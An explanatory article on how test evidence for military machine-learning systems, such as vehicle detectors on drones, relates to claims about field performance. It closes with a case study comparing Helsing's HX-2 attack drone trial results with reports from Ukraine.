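# Test evidence and operational claims for military machine-learning systems

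## What a test shows and what an operational claim says

Armed forces now use machine learning in a wide range of equipment, including software that picks out vehicles in drone video, attack drones that steer themselves onto a target, and language-model agents that prepare options for a commander. Before relying on such a system, they test it with particular data, sites and operators. They must then decide about using it later, in other places, with other operators, and against an enemy who wants it to fail. Test and evaluation is the discipline that gathers and weighs this evidence, and much of its difficulty lies in inferring performance in the field from performance measured in tests.

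Machine learning makes that step harder because a learned software component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules written by hand. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the American handbook for government testers, describes the process, which works roughly as follows for image recognition. Developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, often hundreds of millions. They give it examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the coefficients until the errors stop shrinking. The finished function is the model. Its individual coefficients have no plain meaning, so an engineer cannot read them to find out what the model will do with a tank under a camouflage net, and has to test it on pictures of such tanks and count how many it gets right.

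The same number of tests supports broader conclusions about conventional equipment than about learned components. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly over most of its range of speeds and heights, and testers can use physics to predict where trouble is likely, for instance near the speed of sound. Two measurements therefore reveal a good deal about the points between them. The Department of Defense warns that no such theory exists for most learned components. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and bad results can occur in the middle of the range as well as at its edges.

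### From a score to a statement about use

A test result records the score that a particular version of the software produced on a particular set of inputs. An operational claim is a statement about how a system will perform in the future. To be testable, it must specify the system, the task, the level of performance, the conditions, the users and the period for which it holds.

An invented example shows the gap. A small surveillance drone films the ground while a detector, a learned component on board, searches the video for armoured vehicles and sends an alert to an operator several kilometres away. The drone and its maker are fictitious, and so are all the figures for it. The maker promises that the detector will "find armoured vehicles reliably". Nobody can test that. Which vehicles, from what height, in what weather? How many misses does "reliably" allow, and how many alerts over tractors?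 A version that testers could work with might run:

> When a trained army operator uses version 1.0 of the detector on the drone's own camera and computer, it has at least 90% recall for armoured vehicles and raises no more than two false alarms per flying hour. The claim holds in the operating domain "temperate farmland by day", which means daylight, no snow or fog, and open or lightly wooded farmland in central Europe, with the drone 200 to 500 metres above the ground. It holds for twelve months after release if nobody changes the software.

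Recall here means the share of armoured vehicles in the camera's view that the detector reports. The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the claim should hold. The European Union's civil aviation safety agency, EASA, similarly looks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The restated claim is much narrower than the maker's promise, and its wording makes clear to a buyer that a good score in July does not support any claim about flights over snow in January.

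### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose testers show the detector 10,000 stored images, of which 500 contain an armoured vehicle. It raises an alert on 450 of those 500 (true positives) and misses 50 (false negatives). Among the 9,500 images without a vehicle, it raises an alert on 95 (false positives, or false alarms) and raises none on the other 9,405 (true negatives). Testers calculate several measures from these four counts.

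| Measure | Calculation | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (probability of detection) | true positives ÷ all images with a vehicle | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% |
| Precision | true positives ÷ all alerts | 450 ÷ 545 = 83% |
| False-alarm rate | false positives ÷ all images without a vehicle | 95 ÷ 9,500 = 1% |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98.6%. It is nearly useless as a measure here because a detector that never raised an alert would still score 95%. The Department of Defense gives a more extreme example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

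Recall can also mislead, since a detector that raised an alert on every image would have perfect recall. Developers can usually increase recall by lowering the threshold at which the model reports a vehicle, but this also increases false alarms, so the claim needs to set a minimum for recall and a maximum for false alarms. Some testers combine precision and recall into a single figure, such as the F1 score, but that treats the two as equally important, and few commanders would weigh them equally.

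A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms in flight. If the detector examines one image per second, an hour's flight over empty fields yields 3,600 images, and a false-alarm rate of 1% means 36 false alarms, while the claim allows two. Precision is even more fragile because it depends on how common vehicles are. In the test, one image in 20 contained a vehicle. If only one in 1,000 does on a real patrol, and recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, precision drops from 83% to about 8%, which means about eleven in twelve alerts are wrong.

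### Four matches between test and use

Testers collect evidence from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that this evidence supports a claim about the system in service only so far as each of the four matches actual use.

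The test article is the exact version and configuration tested. For the drone, it includes the camera and the onboard computer as well as the model. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explains that training often takes more computing power than a fielded system can carry. The smaller operational hardware may store numbers less precisely, so the same model can give different answers on it. Dstl concludes that a test mostly gives confidence in one combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that a change to any of them calls for another test. A score from the developer's workstation therefore applies to a different article from the one that flies. Richard and colleagues point out that a language-model agent that keeps a memory can also become a different article from one week to the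 next, even though nobody has declared a change.

Conditions include the people and the enemy as well as terrain and weather. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance*, an older document from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, says a realistic test needs, among other things, typical operators and maintainers and an adequate representation of the threat. It is easy to test with the wrong operators, since the engineers who built a detector know how it tends to fail and will discount or correct errors that would mislead an ordinary soldier. No test will match every condition. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. Testers can argue about whether the remaining differences between the test and operational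 use matter for the claim.

Even a test in the right place and season covers only some of the cases. The 500 vehicle images might show 500 vehicles, or three tanks filmed over two afternoons, and the recall figure would look the same. Testers also need data that the model has not learned from. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their own data for this purpose. For operational evaluation, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test set, which shares no item with the developers' data and which the developers never see. This guards against a model that has memorised its examples, or a developer who has tuned it to the test. It does little to reveal a gap common to both sets. If neither the training images nor the test images include vehicles under nets, the score will be high despite the gap. The manual therefore also calls for examples unlike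 the training data, to show how the model performs when conditions change.

Finally, the test and the claim should use the same measure. The invented test counted images, while the claim concerns vehicles. A tank that crosses the camera's view may appear in a hundred images, but the operator needs only one alert, in time to act. Recall of 90% per image could mean that the detector detects every vehicle in most of its images, which would be excellent. It could also mean that the detector misses one vehicle in ten entirely, perhaps because it does not recognise vehicles of that type. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and the Department of Defense considers that the wrong metric may be more harmful than none.

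A strong match in one respect does not make up for a weak match in another. If a system is tested on a million images but on the wrong computer, the results are still evidence only about that computer. Whoever makes the claim has to defend all four matches, usually in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that ties evidence to a stated claim.

### Model, developmental and operational tests

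In a model test, testers feed inputs to the learned component alone and score its outputs. The test on the 10,000 images is an example. Government testers cannot always run a model test, because some suppliers deliver a system without giving access to the model inside it.

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system, to find faults and check the design against its specification. It can include model tests, but it also covers the assembled machine, since parts that work alone may not work together. For example, engineers might fly the complete drone over a range with vehicles parked at known positions to learn whether vibration or the onboard computer lowers the model's score.

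The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users". For the drone, an ordinary reconnaissance unit would use it in an exercise against opponents who hide their vehicles, and testers would record whether the unit found the vehicles in time.

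As testing moves from stored images to field exercises, the test article, the conditions and the measure come closer to real use, but the number of trials falls. Testing on ten thousand images costs little, while a reconnaissance unit on a two-week exercise might come across forty vehicles. Evidence for the invented claim would need both the images, for the number of trials, and the exercise, for everything the images leave out.

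American practice for aircraft has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing separate. As the National Academies describe it, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, and a system that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to developmental testing, and if it passes, it goes to operational units. The National Academies found that this clear division worked well for most Air Force weapons for some 70 years but does not work for AI, because developers must keep retraining a model as conditions change. Under the Department of Defense's manual, operational testing therefore continues while a system is in service.

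Language-model agents fit the scheme least well. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model in such a system from the agent, which adds memory, tools and a control loop, and from the deployed system, in which several agents work with human operators. A test of the model alone misses faults that arise only when these parts are combined. It also misses how an early error spreads, since the output of each step becomes the input to the next. The 2024 manual does not cover generative AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, the training from labelled examples that produces most detectors, and defers the rest until test procedures mature.

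### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Richard and colleagues distinguish three steps that people often call simply "test". Testing generates data under stated conditions, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and the determination to field weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. Suppose testing in the exercise produces 36 detections out of 40 vehicles. Evaluators then judge whether that result, in that place and against those opponents, supports "at least 90%" across temperate farmland by day. Somebody outside the test organisation usually makes the determination, and it need not follow the evaluators' verdict. A brigade might sensibly take a drone that falls short of the claim if it has no other means of reconnaissance, or might refuse one that meets the claim if it has good alternatives.

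An assurance authority is a body or official that judges whether the evidence is good enough to support a decision about using a system. In each country, several bodies make these judgements or set the rules for them.

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets policy for operational testing and reviews it, independently of the officials who buy weapons. However, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the Director's office's capacity for oversight. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing on major programmes. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance and methods for testing AI, and the operational test agencies plan and run the operational tests.

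*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is the British Ministry of Defence's main policy on adopting AI safely and responsibly. The UK Defence Journal reported that each major organisation within the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. The Military Aviation Authority regulates air safety across defence and enforces the rules.

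## Why field performance departs from test scores

A detector can score 90% in a test and still do much worse in use. The reason is often distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop and test the system and the data it receives in the field. Weather, terrain and the enemy can all cause it. In other cases the test is at fault, for example because the test images were nearly copies of the training images, or because engineers shrank the model after testing to fit a drone's computer. Several causes usually act at once, and it is useful to separate them because collecting more data, the usual remedy, fixes only some of them.

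### A different mix of conditions

An overall accuracy figure is an average of the accuracy in each condition, weighted by the share of images taken in that condition. Suppose the army wants to fly the invented drone in winter too, and the detector is right on 95% of images in clear weather, 80% in haze and 40% in snow.

| Weather | Accuracy | Share of test images | Contribution to test score | Share of field images | Contribution to field score |
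|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 80% | 76.0 | 30% | 28.5 |
| Haze | 80% | 15% | 12.0 | 30% | 24.0 |
| Snow | 40% | 5% | 2.0 | 40% | 16.0 |
| All | | 100% | **90.0%** | 100% | **68.5%** |

The detector's accuracy in each kind of weather is the same in both cases, but its overall accuracy drops by more than 20 points because there is more snow. Testers can guard against this fairly easily by publishing the accuracy for each condition, so that a unit can weight those figures by how common each condition is where it will fly.

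That works only if each condition is narrow enough for one figure to describe it, and "haze" is probably too broad. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added artificial fog in ten steps to colour video of small drones filmed from the ground, then ran a common detector trained only on clear images. The detector's mean average precision, which summarises precision over the whole range of alert thresholds and runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.956 in clear air to 0.048 in the thickest fog.

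Most of the detector's performance loss came in the first few steps of added fog. On a stricter version of the measure, the lightest fog accounted for about a third of the loss, and the first three steps for about 70%. Recall fell from 92% to 38% by the third step. Testers who tried only clear air and thick fog, and drew a straight line between the two results, would have badly overestimated the detector's performance in light fog. The exact figures will not carry over to real fog, because the software made the fog thickest at the centre of the image, where most of the drones were. With evenly spread fog, the losses were smaller but the curve had a similar shape.

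### Rare targets

Precision falls as targets become rarer, as it did on the invented drone's patrol. The size of the drop depends on prevalence, the share of images that contain a target:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

If a detector with 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate processes 10,000 images, half of which contain a target, it raises 4,750 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so its precision is about 98%. If only one image in a hundred contains a target, it raises 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, and its precision falls to about 32%.

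*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a satellite radar service in daily use. The service's classifier searches radar images of the ocean for internal waves, which travel below the surface and leave faint bands on it. Experts check its detections, so every false alarm takes up their time. On a test set with equal numbers of wave and wave-free images, the classifier had a precision of 79%. In service, where about one image in twenty shows a wave, its precision was 19%. The test figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 25%. At that rate, the formula gives a precision of about 17% when one image in twenty shows a wave, so the lower share of wave images accounts for nearly the whole drop.

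Testers can do this calculation before fielding if they know how common targets will be. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that a detector's average precision on two datasets rich in positives was 95.5%, while its precision on a dataset with about one positive in ten was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula had predicted. In war, however, testers may not know the prevalence in advance. The wave service learned its own rate only after experts had checked many of the classifier's detections.

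A balanced test can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. It finds that if one image in a hundred were synthetic, one detector would have a precision of 57%, while a combination of several detectors would have 13% because its false-alarm rate was more than nine times as high. That difference mattered much less in the balanced comparison.

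Prevalence explains only part of the wave service's drop in performance. Its developers built a better model, which had a precision of 99.6% on balanced data and 92.7% on a sealed test set with one positive in twenty. In service, precision fell to 79% and recall fell from 83% to 67%. The images that experts checked in service contained a larger share of waves than the sealed set, which should have raised precision. Pinelo and colleagues also found that the model's chance of scoring a random wave image above a random wave-free one fell from 99.3% to 93.3%, so it had become worse at telling the two apart.

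### New terrain, angles and vehicles

During training, a model can learn any feature of the images that separates one class from another, whether or not it belongs to the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this in synthetic aperture radar, which builds images of the ground from radar echoes. The main public test for vehicle recognition with this radar is MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles released in the late 1990s. Modern networks score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on the ground that remained around the edge. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network scored 63.3% with the vehicle removed from the images,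 compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Such clues fail when the vehicle moves to a different scene. Shaya trained a network on whole images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes but 22.8% in a factory, a town and woodland. Blanking out the background in both training and testing raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Part of the remaining loss probably comes from changes in the radar image of the vehicle itself. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer dataset, shows that the same vehicle at the same radar angle looks different in different scenes, partly because nearby objects hide it or their echoes overlap with it.

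Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. A drone that flies higher than planned, or closer to its target, can create such a gap without anyone thinking the environment has changed.

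A model that works on ordinary photographs may do poorly on aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors that look for whatever object a user names. None achieved an F1 score above 28% on aerial images, and one raised 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models can have the same test score and react differently to the same shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. The models may differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting values of the coefficients and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues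 found that such models performed differently in stress tests. For example, their models for reading retinal photographs performed alike on familiar types of camera but differently on a type not used in training.

This happens because the test data do not determine which clues a model uses. If one version of the drone's detector relies on the shape of a vehicle's hull and another on the tracks the vehicle leaves in a field, their scores could be identical all summer but differ after the first snowfall.

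Shaya's work contains a looser example from radar. Two networks each scored 99.1% on MSTAR and were within half a point of each other on the standard ATRNet-STAR test. One was first trained on about 180,000 radar images, the other on ordinary photographs. With the vehicle removed, the radar-trained network did four to six points better on these tests, which means it relied more on the background. In new scenes, the radar-trained network scored 16.8% and the other scored 22.8%. Shaya draws little from this ranking because the networks also differed in design and the dataset's official results put them in the opposite order in new scenes.

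Some properties vary far more between seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof shows that no small change can alter the model's answer. This share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points over ten seeds, while an earlier study of ordinary accuracy on photographs found a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds. A developer could therefore retrain a model and see the same accuracy even though the new model is much more fragile.

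The Department of Defense tells testers in its manual to allow for the possibility that several training runs on the same data will yield different models. A test of one model is thus weak evidence about its retrained successor, even if their accuracy matches. This variation also complicates competitions between suppliers. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations of medical imaging to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one model better than another.

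### Leaks and repeated tuning

Test images can leak into training even when no image is in both sets. Successive frames of a video are almost identical, and so are radar images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions. If developers shuffle all their images and set aside a random 20% for testing, many test images will have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the model can score well by memorizing.

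The fog experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The developers chose the version of the detector that did best on the validation images, which came from different parts of the same videos as the training images. The test images came from separate videos. In clear air, the detector scored 0.698 on the validation images and 0.567 on the test images, using the stricter form of mean average precision. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, since the videos also differed in other ways and choosing a version by its validation score tends to inflate that score.

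Satellites return to the same places, so Pinelo and colleagues faced a similar problem. They froze their data before dividing it, kept images from the same pass together, and set aside a test set that they used only once, with a threshold they had already fixed. But images of one site from different passes could still end up in both the training and test sets. The test set therefore measured performance on new images better than performance on new places, which may partly explain why performance was lower in service.

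Repeated use of a test set can inflate scores even when the set contains no near-duplicates. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the detector, all with a true recall of 90%, and scores each on 500 images of vehicles. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of them will typically score between 92% and 93%, and the developer will report that figure in good faith. Smaller test sets make the effect larger. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes validation sets in which some important groups had only two examples. An extensive search could select a model that got both right by luck, and validation scores significantly overestimated performance on the final test. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*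 (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns of the same danger when developers keep revising their data and model in response to test results.

Even the independent test set that the Department of Defense requires stops working if testers send the developer detailed results after every attempt, because the developer can then tune to that set too.

### Changes made for the fielded hardware

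To run a model on a drone's small computer, engineers may store its coefficients less precisely, delete those that seem to matter least, or convert the model to a format that another type of chip can run. Each step changes the calculation slightly. If the alert threshold is 0.50, the detector will still report a tank in the open when its confidence score falls from 0.97 to 0.96, but will miss a tank half hidden by trees when its score falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The changes therefore tend to make the detector miss hard cases, and if the test set contains few of those, the average score will hardly change.

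In its manual, the Department of Defense asks evaluators to consider how compression and conversion affect a model when it moves between platforms. The National Academies found that computing hardware varies dramatically across Air Force platforms, so this could mean many separate checks.

Changes in how the system prepares images can matter as much as changes to the model. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained their detector on images shrunk to 640 pixels across, then ran it on images of 1,280 pixels. Although the larger images contained more detail, recall for small drones fell from 94.7% to 91.7% in clear air, and from 62.4% to 51.7% in light fog, because the drones appeared at a different scale than in training. An engineer who fits a sharper camera to the drone could cause the same kind of loss while believing that the system had improved.

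### An enemy who adapts

Average accuracy across conditions is a poor guide to performance against a competent enemy, because it assumes that nobody is choosing the conditions. The detector described earlier is 95% accurate in clear weather and 40% accurate in snow. An opponent who works out the difference can move vehicles only when it snows. The detector's accuracy against that opponent is then 40%, whatever the local climate and whatever weights the testers used.

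Decoys reduce precision. Suppose an area holds ten real vehicles and ten inflatable ones, and the detector reports 95% of the real vehicles and 80% of the decoys. On average it will raise 9.5 correct alerts and 8 false ones, so its precision is about 54% even if it raises no other false alerts. Camouflage lowers recall, especially if it covers the features the model relies on. Nobody tried to deceive the networks in Shaya's experiments, but the results suggest that if a model depends on the background, parking a tank in a factory yard may hide it better than painting it.

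Jamming can disrupt the rest of a system without affecting the detector. If the drone loses its link, a correct alert arrives late, and if it loses satellite navigation, the alert may give the wrong position. Armed forces also use learned components to recognise such interference, and these have the same weakness as other detectors. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) notes earlier work showing that learned detectors of jamming and of false navigation signals perform worse on real data. A review of radar target recognition, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), lists jamming, small deliberate alterations to the input, new types of target and new sensors among the things a system must withstand.

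An opponent's methods also change after the test. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists adversary responses to friendly tactics as one source of drift, the decline in a model's performance as its surroundings change. Even a test against a skilled opposing team shows only how the system performs against the tactics that team thought of.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Sometimes a system scores as well on the chosen measure in the field as it did in testing, but still performs poorly. In the fog experiment, the boxes that the detector drew around drones fitted about as well in thick fog as in clear air. A tester who reported only this measure would have missed the problem, because it covers only the drones that the detector found, and the detector found hardly any in thick fog.

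Measures that ignore the alert threshold have a similar limitation, which medical researchers encounter when they look for rare early cancers. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) explains that scores for how well a model ranks cases do not reflect the burden of false alarms. Even balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the groups with and without disease, can make a model look more useful than it is when nearly everyone is healthy.

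The more serious mismatch is between detections and their effect on the mission. Suppose the drone's detector finds nine vehicles out of ten. That may be excellent if all ten are trucks, but if the missed vehicle is the air-defence launcher that the patrol went out to find, the mission has failed despite a recall of 90%. Recall gives every vehicle the same weight and doesn't measure whether the alert came in time or whether anyone acted on it. The Department of Defense therefore wants evaluators to tie correct and incorrect outputs to mission effectiveness. It also wants them to check the function that the model optimised during training. A developer who trained the detector to treat all errors alike has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to count a missed launcher as no worse than a missed truck.

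### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each answer. A model is well calibrated if these scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Users can then decide which alerts to trust and which to pass to an analyst. Developers calibrate a model on data from known conditions, and its scores may no longer match its accuracy when conditions change. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods perform poorly under such distribution shift. Tests in known conditions may also fail to show which models will stay well calibrated in new ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that retinal imaging models with similar calibration on familiar cameras differed on an unfamiliar one.

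A detector's confidence can be too high or too low. Levy Birkental and colleagues' detector became underconfident in fog. From the fifth step onwards, it made no confident correct detections even though the drones were still there, so an operator would see the same result as if the sky were empty.

Misplaced confidence is harder to catch. Shaya trained a network on 40 types of vehicle but, for ten of them, left out all images from the radar angle used in the test. When the nearest training angle for those ten was 45 degrees away, the network recognised them only 9% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. Accuracy would have been 22.4% if no type had training images from the test angle, so including that angle for the other 30 types made the network worse at recognising these ten. Shaya did not report confidence scores, but the network could not answer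 "unknown" and did well on the other 30 types, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. As a safeguard that does not rely on confidence, Shaya proposes referring an image to an analyst whenever the training library has nothing close to its radar angle, which is always known.

A fixed alert threshold can go out of date quickly. Pinelo and colleagues scored their improved model on images that experts had checked after the developers froze their data. Over a window of about ten days, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold rose from 0.34% to 1.0%. Precision, calculated for the same prevalence, fell from 92.7% to 81.0%. The model still ranked wave images above others almost as well as before, so much of the problem was where the threshold now fell among the model's scores.

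Researchers have tried to use confidence scores and other outputs to predict how far accuracy will fall in new conditions, without labelled data. Such forecasts would be valuable to armed forces, which rarely learn what every target really was. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods on 29 shifted datasets. The methods failed where the training data contained strong spurious correlations, meaning clues that accompany a class without being part of it. The backgrounds in Shaya's radar images are such clues, so the forecasts are least dependable in a situation where military users would need them.

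### What more data can cure

More data helps most when the model has seen too little of a condition and the sensor can still pick up the target. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second detector on equal parts clear and foggy images. At the fifth fog step, it scored 0.408 on the stricter measure, compared with 0.088 for the detector trained on clear images. In the thickest fog, it scored only 0.093. If fog has removed the contrast between a drone and the sky, more training images cannot restore it, and a different sensor may be the only remedy. The same software generated the training and test fog, so the gain in real fog could be smaller. Even so, *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up the images before detection.

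The kind of data matters more than the amount. The wave service's precision rose by 4.5 percentage points, with recall held at 80%, when it trained on a wider variety of wave-free images. Changing the ratio of wave to wave-free images to resemble real use did not help. Shaya kept the number of radar images fixed and found that adding angles further from the test angle could lower the score. In a test at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, while one trained at 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%. Adding angles might help if each had plenty of images, but Shaya did not test that. More images of the same kind do little to resolve underspecification, because competing models already give the same answers on them. Images from new conditions can show which models rely on the wrong clues.

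Developers may train a model on artificial images when real ones are scarce, as they often are for enemy equipment. The Department of Defense cautions that such a model will work in the real world only if the artificial images share the relevant patterns with real data, and that developers and operators usually do not know beforehand which patterns are relevant.

Other causes need different remedies. Extra training images may lower the false-alarm rate, but they do not make targets more common, so buyers have to calculate precision for the prevalence they expect. If data has leaked between the training and test sets, developers have to divide it again, and adding more frames from the same videos would make the leak worse. Only a test on the fielded computer can show how compression has affected performance, and adding images does not fix a bad measure. Recent images of an enemy's decoys will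 help until the enemy builds different ones. Labelled data from the field can restore calibration, but only while conditions stay the same.

New training data can also make a model worse in conditions it already handled well. The detector trained on fog did 9.1% worse in clear air than the one trained only on clear images. Adelard explains that retraining changes a model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled correctly, and is likely to introduce new errors. A developer who adds snow images to the training set therefore has to test the detector again in clear weather.

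## Recorded cases in which trials and field results differed

Armed forces rarely publish enough for outsiders to compare a system's trials with its results in war. Much of the public record consists of leaked documents, remarks by officials and companies' replies to bad press. A weapon with a learned component can also fail for reasons unrelated to that component, such as a stuck launcher or a jammed radio, so the cause of each failure matters as much as the overall success rate.

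### Helsing's HX-2 attack drone

The most fully documented case is the HX-2, a 12-kilogram attack drone from the Munich company Helsing. When it launched the drone, Helsing (2024) advertised a range of up to 100 kilometres and promised that artificial intelligence would make the drone resistant to jamming. The defence publisher Janes quoted company material that went further, calling the drone "immune to electronic warfare". If jamming cut the link to the operator, the HX-2 would still be able to search for, identify and attack targets.

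In January 2026 Helsing said that the HX-2 had "consistently scored hit rates very close to or of 100%" in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya, according to the trade journalist Chomsky in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. Chomsky does not report how many shots were fired or describe the targets or any jamming.

Reports from Ukraine were very different. That same month Bloomberg described an internal German military presentation from November 2025 and interviewed five people who knew how the drones had performed. According to the Kyiv Post's account of Bloomberg's report, only 25% of the HX-2s could launch when Ukraine's 14th Regiment tested them at the front. The German newspaper WELT then reported on a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. According to Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*,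 that document recorded hits in 5 of 14 cases, or 36%. Fourteen attempts are too few to estimate the true hit rate precisely, but a drone that hit 95% of the time would almost never miss nine of them. If the document is right, the drones or the conditions must have differed from those in the trials.

The 25% is the share of drones that got into the air, and the 36% is the share of attempts that ended in a hit. It is unclear whether the 14 attempts included failed launches. If they did not, and both rates held generally, 100 drones brought to the front would produce 25 flights and about nine hits. If they did, the hit rate among drones that flew was higher than 36%. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports that Helsing, in its defence, called "the hit rate of the first flights" encouraging. This is the more favourable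 measure, and it excludes drones that never left the catapult.

Most of the reported causes lie outside the learned component. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical faults in the catapult, and three said jamming near the front cut the link to the operator. WELT's list included unstable video and inflexible touch controls, which forced operators into risky manoeuvres. It also included a limited ability to acquire targets, which could result from weak image-recognition software, a poor camera or a broken video signal.

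Helsing's drones may have flown in the front-line tests without their learned component. Helsing was supposed to supply three AI functions: guidance on the way to the target area, recognition of the target in the camera image, and guidance during the final approach. In the Kyiv Post's account of the German presentation, the drones lacked everything needed for all three. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* describes the same presentation but reports only that some functions were missing. If all three were missing, the tests provided no evidence about how well Helsing's AI recognises or follows a target. Their absence might also help explain why jamming affected the drones so badly, since a drone that cannot finish an attack alone depends on its radio. Helsing's claim about jamming, however, concerned the whole drone, and a drone delivered without the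 promised software does not give the buyer the resistance Helsing claimed.

Helsing rejected many of these findings, including the high rate of failed launches. It told The Defense Post (*Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*) that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified". A German defence ministry spokeswoman confirmed that the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. This weakens the presentation's authority but does not show that its figures were wrong. Helsing also said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the drone and that the unit that had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more.

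Helsing also argued that Ukraine had used only a "low double-digit number" of HX-2s at the front, too few to judge the drone, according to *Türkiye'den TB2 SİHA almaları gündeme gelmişti! Kendi İHA'ları resmen çuvalladı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit. This objection to the 36% is reasonable, but it applies equally to the "encouraging" hit rate from the first flights. Helsing cited confidentiality when it declined to say whether the drones in Ukraine differed technically from those that Germany planned to buy.

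Later results were better. In spring 2026, American and British troops tested the HX-2 under jamming in Lithuania and hit 15 of 17 targets, according to RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026), citing WELT, reports that soldiers also used the HX-2 to find and follow targets because an American reconnaissance drone could not cope with the interference. Helsing said it had by then substantially modernised the HX-2 in response to combat experience.

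Figures from combat also rose. The developers said about 70% of missions succeeded, according to a New York Times report that the Ukrainian agency UNIAN summarised in *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає дрони для України*. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade told a state-owned outlet that about 80% of the drones they launched hit their target. In October, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cited an industry source who said that demand was growing and that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year. Helsing told Janes that the drone had achieved a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of trials in Portugal.

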